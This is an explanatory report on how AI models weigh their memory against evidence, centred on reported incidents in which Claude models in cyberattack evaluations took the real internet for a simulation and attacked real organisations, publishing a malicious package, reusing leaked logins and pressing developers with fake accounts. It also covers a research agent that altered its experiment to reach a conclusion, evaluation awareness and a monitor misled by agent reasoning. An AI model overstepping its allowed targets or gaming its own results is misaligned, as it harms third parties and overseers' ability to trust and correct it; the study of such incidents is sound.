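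ChatGPT probably gave its wrong answer because it hadn't seen a news report, not because it had read one and disbelieved it. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, describes how researchers at the Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question two days later. This time it searched the web and answered correctly, and the researchers concluded that the first answer was wrong because the system had not searched. Searching takes time and money, so companies use software to decide which questions need it.

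That makes it a case of not looking and then denying the capture without justification. The training data of that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024, so its memory would contain no trace of the capture whether or not it had happened. The missing trace therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it was no evidence either way. The friar in Perugia made the same mistake when he treated the failure of weak telescopes to show Jupiter's moons as evidence against Galileo. ChatGPT could have answered that it had no information about January 2026.

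### Knowing the date and using it

Telling a model the date at the start of every conversation may change less than it seems to. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tests which year models treat as the present in two ways. The first test asks a model directly for the current year. The second gives it fragments such as "In 1960 there" to see whether it continues with a past verb like "was" or with a verb like "is" or "will". The year at which past verbs stop being more probable is the present implied by the model's grammar. In 13 models that had been through only the first stage of training, this year was on average about ten months from the end of the training data.

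After training a small model called OLMo2-1B to use a statement of the current year, the researchers then told it that the year was each one from 1900 to 2250. When they asked it for the year, it gave exactly the one they had stated 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by its verb tenses matched only 1.7% of the time. For example, when they told it that the year was 2058, it answered 2058, but its verb tenses implied that the present was 2030, so it would still have written about 2040 as the future.

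Other models had the same problem to different degrees. Qwen3.5-9B always repeated the year correctly, but its verbs matched it only 1.1% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B's verbs matched most often, at 53%. When van Adrichem and colleagues instead edited the parameters of small models to correct the verbs, those models still answered the direct question with 2022 or 2023. The models seem to store the year and the choice of verbs in different ways, so correcting one leaves the other unchanged.

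This was a hard test, since most of the years were far from the present and only an exact match counted. The small model's verbs did match when the stated year was 2029. The test also measured grammar, which is only a small part of reasoning about time. But the result may help explain how Gemini could pick up from its instructions that the year was 2026 and still treat news from that year as fiction.

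### Accepting false premises

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* that chatbots also make the opposite mistake. Over two weeks in February 2026, they asked six chatbots with web search 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC news. The four best systems got more than 90% right. The researchers then changed a detail in some of the English questions so that each rested on a false premise. One question was what share of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, the White House had begun or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC had reported 53%, but that figure came from a different organisation. A chatbot could avoid accepting the false premise by choosing the option that it had insufficient information.

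Four chatbots that had answered 88% to 96% of normal questions correctly did much worse on these:

| Chatbot | Noticed the false premise | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

Random guessing would have been right about 17% of the time. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Grok 4 detected fewer traps than Gemini but gave more right answers, because its search often found the correct facts anyway. Gemini and Claude often detected that something was wrong but still chose a wrong answer, though a user who read their reasoning would have seen a warning. The researchers asked each chatbot only 100 questions, which they had designed to mislead.

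In January, ChatGPT told people that a true event was false, and in February another OpenAI model accepted false details as true. Making a chatbot less likely to accept users' claims would reduce the second kind of mistake but increase the first. A chatbot relying only on its training cannot distinguish an event that happened yesterday from an invented one, because its training included neither. Searching the web can reduce both kinds of mistake. When Suzgun and colleagues switched off web search, accuracy on the normal English questions fell by 31 to 46 points.

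Open conflict between a model's memory and a document seems to be fairly rare in everyday use. Suzgun and colleagues used three language models to sort 1,497 errors on the normal questions by cause. In over 70% of them, the chatbot had failed to find the right source. In 123, or 8.2%, it had found evidence and overridden it with its own reasoning or beliefs. That is about 1% of all 12,600 answers, though all three models agreed on the cause of only about half of the errors. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, likewise warns that artificial tests exaggerate how often models resist documents, because the documents that real searches return seldom contradict what a model has learned so directly.

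### Why neither source should always win

A model that always followed its documents would be easy to correct but also easy to deceive, because anyone who could put a false sentence on a web page it reads could control its answer. A model that always followed its memory would reject any report of events after its training and keep its old mistakes. Without documents, the five models in Jeripity Venkata's test answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly.

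Even the same document can deserve different treatment on different questions. Suppose documents from a certain website are right 90% of the time, and a model's memory of who directed a famous film is right 95% of the time. The two disagree, and one of them is right. If their errors are independent, the odds in favour of memory are:

**(0.95 × 0.10) to (0.05 × 0.90), or about 2 to 1**

Now suppose the question is who holds a certain public office, and the model's two-year-old memory has only a 60% chance of still being right. The odds in favour of memory are then (0.60 × 0.10) to (0.40 × 0.90), or 1 to 6. When the sources disagree, a model that always trusts the document will get the film wrong about two times in three, and one that always trusts its memory will get the office-holder wrong six times in seven.

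Augenstein reports that her group found documents easily changed models' answers about facts that never change but had less effect on answers about facts that change regularly, though the reverse should be true. How often a fact changes predicted resistance better than the subject's popularity did. Models may resist correction on changing facts because their training text contains different answers from different years and they have learned them all. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect, but most of the questions in that study concerned fixed facts, such as who wrote a book.

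In practice, a model rarely has a figure for how often a website is right, so it has to judge the claim and the source together. Jeripity Venkata suggests instructing models to check claims from unverified sources against their own knowledge. That might stop some planted falsehoods, but nobody has shown that it works against a determined attacker, and it can't verify claims about events too recent to be in the model's training data.

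### Do AI research agents change their minds?

An AI research agent is a language model that runs experiments or calculations by itself and decides what to do next. Data that contradict its hypothesis come from its own work rather than from someone else's document. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied more than 25,000 runs by agents built on three models. The tasks ranged from simulating molecules, where the agent mainly had to follow a procedure, to identifying the substances in a simulated solution, where it had to form and test hypotheses.

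The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step of a run, for example as stating a hypothesis, gathering evidence or updating a belief. In 68% of runs the agent obtained a result and went on without using it. In 53% it stated a hypothesis but never designed a test for it. It revised a belief because of contrary evidence in 26% of runs, and in 71% it never updated a belief. Agents ignored evidence somewhat less often when the task required hypotheses, but they still did so in 60% of those runs.

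These figures do not mean that the agents rejected contrary evidence 71% of the time, because an agent whose first hypothesis is correct has no need to revise it, and one following a known procedure may not need a hypothesis. The 68% is more worrying, because an agent that does not use its results cannot notice when they show that it is wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the three models studied, so it was partly judging its own work. All three models were older than the best ones available when the paper appeared in April 2026.

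A more direct measure is to have the agent record how probable it thinks each hypothesis is. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a system that does this and links every change in probability to a specific piece of evidence. In the runs it reports, agents that only made plans did not start explicitly revising their beliefs on their own. Agents using the system did, but every hypothesis they initially rated above 0.7 ended up supported. That could mean that the agents chose well or that they discounted evidence against hypotheses they already favoured. If hypotheses rated 0.8 are true 80% of the time, five of them will all be true about a third of the time, but twenty will all be true only about 1% of the time.

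One case in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a set of 100 research tasks, shows how an agent can protect a conclusion. An agent built on DeepSeek's V4 Pro model had to test how accurately computer models could detect slips in sensor data, using data it generated itself. In its first version the slips were large and accuracy reached 100%. In a later version the agent made the slips much smaller and noisier, and no model exceeded 85%. It then announced that the data had refuted the hypothesis. In its log, the agent considered whether the artificial data might be harder than real data and called this plausible, but then dismissed the possibility with three arguments that didn't address it.

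This is biased reasoning, the selective interpretation of evidence in favour of what one already wants to do or believe. The agent thought of the right objection and could have checked it, since the first version of its experiment had shown that the result depended on the size of the slips. Millikan left out a droplet that disagreed with his other values, whereas this agent changed the experiment until it produced a different result. Someone who read only the agent's conclusion would have thought it was willing to give up a hypothesis.

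Agents may also settle on an approach before they have much evidence. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers gave agents questions from two unpublished papers. In trial runs, the agents had explored too little before committing to an approach, so the researchers set a minimum exploration time. The agents still committed too quickly to unpromising approaches. They ran real experiments without trouble and made a few minor findings that interested the papers' authors, but they did not answer the main questions.

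*Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) gives a more encouraging example, a physics laboratory in which several agents assess one another's work and can stop or redirect an investigation. When an experiment failed, the agents investigated the discrepancy and changed how they collected the data. They therefore doubted the measurement, as the OPERA team did with its neutrinos. That is reasonable if they found a specific fault and the new procedure could still have contradicted their prediction. The DeepSeek agent also changed its procedure, but it had no second agent to ask why the slips had become so small.

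## What happens when an AI agent concludes that its surroundings are not real?

Gemini 3 would not accept that the year was 2025, which wasted some of Karpathy's time. In 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models made similar mistakes about their surroundings while carrying out cyberattacks in tests. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online and broke into the systems of real organisations.

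Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three such incidents, which the company found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In each one, a model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. The practice machines could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the exercises. Anthropic had set no limits on where the models could look for the flag, and had switched off the safeguards that normally block attacks in order to measure what the models could do.

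### Three models on the open internet

Claude Mythos 5 read a document on the practice network with instructions for the fictional company's employees to install a nonexistent software package. It planned to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. Early on, it reasoned that on the real internet this would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet it could see was simulated. It did not recognise the organisations that had signed the websites' security certificates, and it took the systems' date, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged.

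The certificates and the date were genuine. Like Gemini, Mythos 5 should have expected to encounter things newer than its training data, so neither was good evidence of a simulation.

Mythos 5 published the package after about 1,400 actions, mostly attempts to get past PyPI's registration checks. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen real systems had already installed it. Anthropic thinks they all belonged to security companies that scan new software. One company's system leaked its login details, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's database. It mistook the scanners for scripted actors in the exercise, much as QT-1 interpreted every meter reading in terms of the Master's wishes.

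Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, had failed to find its flag on the practice target when it came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It wrote in its reasoning that the website and its users were real, but still assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In all four runs where this happened, it continued the attack and took data.

An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the practice machine shut down automatically. While looking for a replacement, it ran several tests of whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet. It then attacked neighbouring systems and got into one. Much later it recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of bounds and stopped.

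In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to give up eight times, but the command for ending the task didn't work, and the model eventually broke into an outside organisation's machine. It assumed the machine was part of the exercise, though it never described its surroundings as simulated.

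### Anthropic changes its explanation

In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. The models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they found were simulated, because Anthropic had told them so. Exercises of this kind often include realistic details, so a realistic target is not clear evidence that the exercise is over. The company was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself.

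On 9 September Anthropic published a much longer analysis and withdrew most of this. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. It now blamed biased reasoning and recklessness, by which it meant a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

July's explanation was right that an agent whose operators have told it that it is offline should start out nearly sure that it is. But Mythos 5 and the research model mishandled the evidence that followed. Suppose that out of 10,000 exercises, 9,989 run on an ordinary practice network, ten have accidental access to the real internet, and one runs inside a complete copy of the internet. An agent that finds hundreds of working websites can rule out the ordinary network. Accidental access is then ten times as probable as the copy, or about 91% probable.

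These numbers are invented, but copying the whole internet takes far more work than leaving a connection open by mistake. Finding more websites cannot change the ratio, because a perfect copy would contain them too. The research model nevertheless treated evidence that it was not in an ordinary practice network as evidence that someone had built the copy.

### The same evidence without the history

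Anthropic tested for bias by showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 each output from the incident, without the rest of the run, and asking whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as real. In its written reasoning during the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised only three outputs, about 1%, as evidence of the real internet. It had attributed 72% to the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%. Copies of the research model classified 66% of its evidence as real, while the model itself had classified 31% as real.

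This comparison probably exaggerates the bias. Mythos 5 had read that it had no internet access, but the copies saw the outputs without that statement. An agent with good reason to think it is offline should interpret the same output differently. Anthropic also asked the copies the question directly, while Mythos 5 addressed it only when it happened to come up.

The change in Mythos 5's own answers is better evidence, because its instructions stayed the same throughout the run. Anthropic stopped the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 had committed itself to the malicious package, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, even though the model had seen more and more of the real internet in the meantime.

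When a run grows too long for a model to read, software replaces the earlier text with a summary, a step called compaction. After the second compaction, the rate at which Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm rose from near zero to about 40%. Shortening the record of its actions apparently made the model more likely to acknowledge that the harm might be real.

### What happened when Anthropic changed the evidence

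Anthropic also restarted the models from chosen points in the incidents after editing the text they had just read. If a model attacks only because it thinks nothing is real, convincing it that something is real should stop the attack.

| Model | What Anthropic added or changed | What the model then did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to its plan | Signs that the internet was real | Said the target might be real 88% of the time, up from 11%, but went ahead about as often (roughly 45%) |
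| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that a machine was on the public internet | Never used its original route to publish the package, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so |
| Research model, on seeing the real company's name | Nothing | Stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of reruns |
| Research model | A fictional name in place of the real one | Never stopped |
| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the company was real | Always stopped |
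| Opus 4.7 | A registration record showing a long-established business | Acted on the real website 67% of the time, against 69% with no change |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the website that access was not permitted | Acted on it 23% of the time, almost always only to read |
| Opus 4.7 | An instruction from the operator forbidding access | Never acted on it |

The research model's decision to stop had encouraged Anthropic in July, but it now looked like luck. The model had a low chance of stopping within any ten actions. It might still have stopped eventually over a long run, but Anthropic does not know, because that depends on whether each decision to continue makes the model more likely to continue again.

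Opus 4.7, by contrast, already knew that the company was real, so more proof made no difference. Its problem was that it had not asked whether it had permission. When Anthropic asked, it claimed 75% of the time that it was authorised. When Anthropic then asked who had authorised it and whether the authorisation covered a real company's systems, it conceded every time that nobody had.

Reminders about the limits of the task worked on Mythos 5, but only briefly. It stopped 90% of the time immediately after an instruction to touch only the systems named in its task, but 40% of the time when three turns had passed since the instruction. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two models.

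Other AI models graded most of these results, and a Claude model invented the outside systems' responses in the longer reruns. Anthropic's staff could not check every grade. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient will usually be that way in both conditions.

### Did Mythos 5 disbelieve the evidence or rationalise?

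A model that disbelieves the evidence assigns a low probability to being online, whereas one that rationalises is looking for a reason to go on and would have found another if this one had failed. Several of Anthropic's findings suggest that Mythos 5 disbelieved the evidence. A single unambiguous statement that the machine was real stopped it from publishing the package by its original route. Anthropic also found no sign that the model was knowingly dishonest in its reasoning, and the instructions it was given had been false.

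When signs that it was on the real internet changed what Mythos 5 said but not what it did, its claim to be in a simulation cannot have been the whole reason for its actions. Anthropic also found five places where Mythos 5 met such signs and reasoned that its next step would work whether or not the environment was real. None of these steps was itself harmful. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its environment was real, though the research model did.

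Mythos 5's answers also depended on factors unrelated to whether the internet was real. It admitted possible harm 27% of the time when Anthropic described the question as a private note that no operator would read, and 13% of the time otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56% of cases and claimed to be certain that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in 7%.

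Anthropic then tried to read the model's internal activity, using a tool that translates it into sentences. At 234 points in the run, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, and at 44 of them (19%) the tool's sentences implied that it was real. This could mean that the model had doubts it did not write down. But the tool's sentences are sometimes made up, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. The tool also described the model as building a justification for continuing, but the model was writing one at the time, so the description may reflect only the text.

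The evidence best fits a mixed explanation, in which Mythos 5 started with a reasonable belief and then protected it mostly because it was committed to its plan. Its reasoning could be both sincere and biased, like that of the scientists who searched for faults only in unwelcome results. Anthropic's researchers disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

Biased reasoning can also mislead whoever reads it. One of Anthropic's monitors, which uses another AI model to look for dangerous behaviour, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in this incident. When Anthropic showed it the actions and their results without the written reasoning, it flagged about 50%. The reasoning had led it to treat the internet as simulated, so the monitor was no longer an independent check on the agent's account of its surroundings.

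### The test in which the internet was no accident

Between 25 and 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran its own capture-the-flag exercises. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI deliberately gave the models internet access. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* counts 17 such actions by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

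In the worst run, Mythos 5 mistook an unrelated software project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, for part of its target. It submitted malicious code to the project. When the developer in charge rejected the code, the model used fake accounts to press for approval. The developer refused again, and the run timed out. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

In reasoning that iTnews quotes, Mythos 5 this time correctly decided that it was probably 2026 and that GitHub was "genuinely real". But it concluded that the developers were part of the test. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) adds that the model described other people in the same online conversation as real. Mythos 5 now treated only the people it was deceiving as unreal, which is hard to explain as a general mistake about simulations.

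On 23 October AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of the incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put the model into simulated copies of the original exercise. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing the attack would do harm. In some versions they edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test.

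The edits did not reduce the rate of attack. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It also gave invalid arguments that its targets were simulated, but never an invalid argument that they were real. An agent that strongly and honestly expected a simulation would also tend to err in that direction, so these errors alone do not prove bias. But such an expectation cannot explain why the model attacked when it said that real people would be harmed.

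Anthropic's replays suggest that a warning is much more effective before an attack begins than after. Infobae reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of reruns started just before it. When researchers added an explicit warning about real people to the model's notes at that point, the figure fell to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model gave it up in only 2% of reruns, and in 5% when researchers inserted clear evidence that it was dealing with real developers. By then, the model was treating the plan as sound in its own progress notes. The summaries that AISI edited also described work already done, which may be why the edits had so little effect.

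Indifference to harm may not be the whole explanation either. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that the model was hard to stop even when Anthropic told it it was on the wrong path to its objective. A purely ruthless agent would have abandoned a plan that was not going to work. Mythos 5 seems to have resisted any evidence against its plan, whether about other people's interests or its own task.

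### Are newer models better, or do they notice the test?

To compare models, Anthropic built a simulated exercise in September that had no permitted solution, and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. Each figure is a share of 150 runs:

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% |
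| Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Opus 5 | 31% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, both newer than Mythos 5, did much better than it but somewhat worse than the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. So Mythos 5 was an exception in this test, and results did not improve steadily from one model to the next. Anthropic warns against using the results for a detailed ranking. The percentages are probably higher than they would be in a fixed exercise, because an automated examiner was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour.

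Older models showed more bias, however, in another Anthropic test, which scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. Opus 5 averaged about 1.7, Mythos 5.1 about 1.6, and Mythos 5 about 4, while Opus 4.6 averaged higher than that. A model can evidently reason badly and still do little damage, perhaps because it gives up sooner.

Mythos 5 did severe harm in the simulated exercise only when it treated something as unreal in its reasoning. In 76% of these runs, it treated the whole environment as unreal. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but took the people for bots or actors, as it had with the GitHub developers. The newer models also did severe harm only when they described their surroundings as simulated.

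They were right, because Anthropic had simulated the exercise. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. It makes such results hard to interpret, because a model that attacks a fake company after correctly spotting the fake might never attack a real one. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating the behaviour as important evidence of a fault. Mythos 5 gave the same excuse on the real internet, so the excuse does not show that a model would behave well there.

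Evaluation awareness can also make a model look better than it is. A model that suspects its developers are checking its conduct may behave well until it thinks nobody is checking. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two October analyses both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagree over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that in Anthropic's replays, three other models began the attack 0% to 13% of the time, compared with 83% for Mythos 5.

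Anthropic had credited training in September, and it had some experimental evidence. While developing Mythos 5, it trained one version on a few deliberately impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure, but it released a version trained without them. Later it trained a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 on a larger set of these tasks. That copy had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning, compared with 4 for the released model and 6 for the half-trained one.

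This shows that training can reduce biased reasoning in simulated tests, which is where Anthropic measured it. The training may also have taught the model to recognise such tests. In Anthropic's exercise, the newer models concluded less often that they were in a simulation, at least in writing, and did harm less often when they did reach that conclusion. Better values would produce the second result, but so would a suspicion that the examiners were watching for simulated attacks.

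The two explanations predict different results. If a newer model behaves well because it has detected the test, making the exercise more realistic should make it behave worse. If training has made it more careful, greater realism should make no difference or improve its behaviour. Researchers could test this by varying the realism, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5, provided they could make an exercise convincing enough for the newer models.

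Anthropic has a stake in the answer because it trained the models. In September it announced that it had signed an agreement for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the first four incidents independently. METR will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first, and the two organisations can extend it.

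### How sure must an agent be that nothing is real?

An agent does not have to settle whether its surroundings are real before it decides what to do. Suppose that completing a task is worth 10 if the target is simulated, and that the same action costs 1,000 if the target is real. If p is the chance that the target is real, then:

**expected value of acting = (1 − p) × 10 − p × 1,000**

This is zero when p is 10/1,010, or about 1%. Above that, the agent should not act. In general, the threshold is the benefit divided by the sum of the benefit and the harm, so the worse the possible harm, the surer the agent has to be before it acts.

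Soon after Mythos 5 decided to publish the package, Anthropic asked it how likely its target was to be real. In one answer it put the chance at 5%. With the payoffs above, acting at 5% has an expected value of about −40. When Anthropic asked why it was going ahead, the model called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less. At 2% the expected value is still about −10. The model also replied that its next step was only to register an account. That was a fair point, but it later published the package.

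With these payoffs, it matters little whether Mythos 5 truly disbelieved the evidence, because even someone who accepted its estimate should have stopped it. A biased agent can also get round the rule by lowering its estimate until the rule permits what it wants to do. Mythos 5 revised its estimate from 5% to 1–2% without any new evidence.

An agent should therefore ask how often agents like it are wrong about such questions, as should a pilot who may be short of oxygen. When Anthropic replayed the research model's deliberation, the model concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation, though it was online. Even if it would always reach this conclusion in a real simulation, the conclusion would be weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1/0.75, or about 1.3, in favour of a simulation. If the model started out 50% sure that the internet was real, it should still be about 43% sure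 after concluding that it was not.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 to set out how the company wants its models to behave, gives similar advice without the calculations. Under the constitution, Claude should be especially careful about concluding that a situation is unreal, think about what would be at stake if it were real, and err on the side of caution. Claude may also simply report that it cannot see how to do a task. This advice did not prevent the incidents that followed.

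The models' training may have had the opposite effect. Many of Anthropic's training tasks take place on mock websites, where a model is right to think nothing is real. Mythos 5 used this belief to excuse reckless or dishonest behaviour in about 0.025% of its training episodes. In one, it noted that paying with a colleague's card might be financial misuse, then used the card anyway, reasoning that it was in a sandbox. This kind of training gives a model a high prior that it is in a simulation, but training environments are not a fair sample of the places where people will use it.

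### The cost of too much caution

An agent that stopped whenever harm was conceivable would be useless for testing computer security and for many other tasks. The six runs that caused Anthropic's first three incidents were about one in 23,500 of the runs it reviewed. If that was the chance of real harm in each run, and the payoffs are the same as before, models that refused to act in all 141,006 runs would have given up about 1.4 million in completed work to prevent 6,000 in harm.

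So the agent needs evidence about the run it is in, not just a bare possibility. Raising the odds from 1 in 23,500 to the threshold of 1 in 100 takes a likelihood ratio of about 235. Five independent signs would be enough if each were three times as probable on the real internet as in a simulation. Signs from the same network are seldom fully independent, so an agent would need more than five. Mythos 5 had hundreds of outputs that its own copies judged to be real.

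When Anthropic chose which version of Mythos 5 to release, it worried that a safer model would be less useful. It had weak evidence that the impossible training tasks made the model lazy, and its employees found the version trained without them much more usable. Anthropic released that version, which did slightly worse in tests of its behaviour but stayed within the range the company was used to. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake and no longer thinks they were a major cause of the laziness. If that is right, leaving them out made the released model more dangerous for little benefit.

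Some precautions are easy to take because they don't require the agent to work out what is real. Anthropic thinks the models would probably not have gone onto the internet if its instructions had listed the systems they could attack. An agent with such a list can check whether a machine is on it, which would have helped even Opus 4.7, which knew that its target was real. Letting the models give up would also have helped. Anthropic reran the research model's incident with a command for ending an impossible task and a promise that using it would bring no penalty. In every rerun, the model quit within four turns of losing its target.
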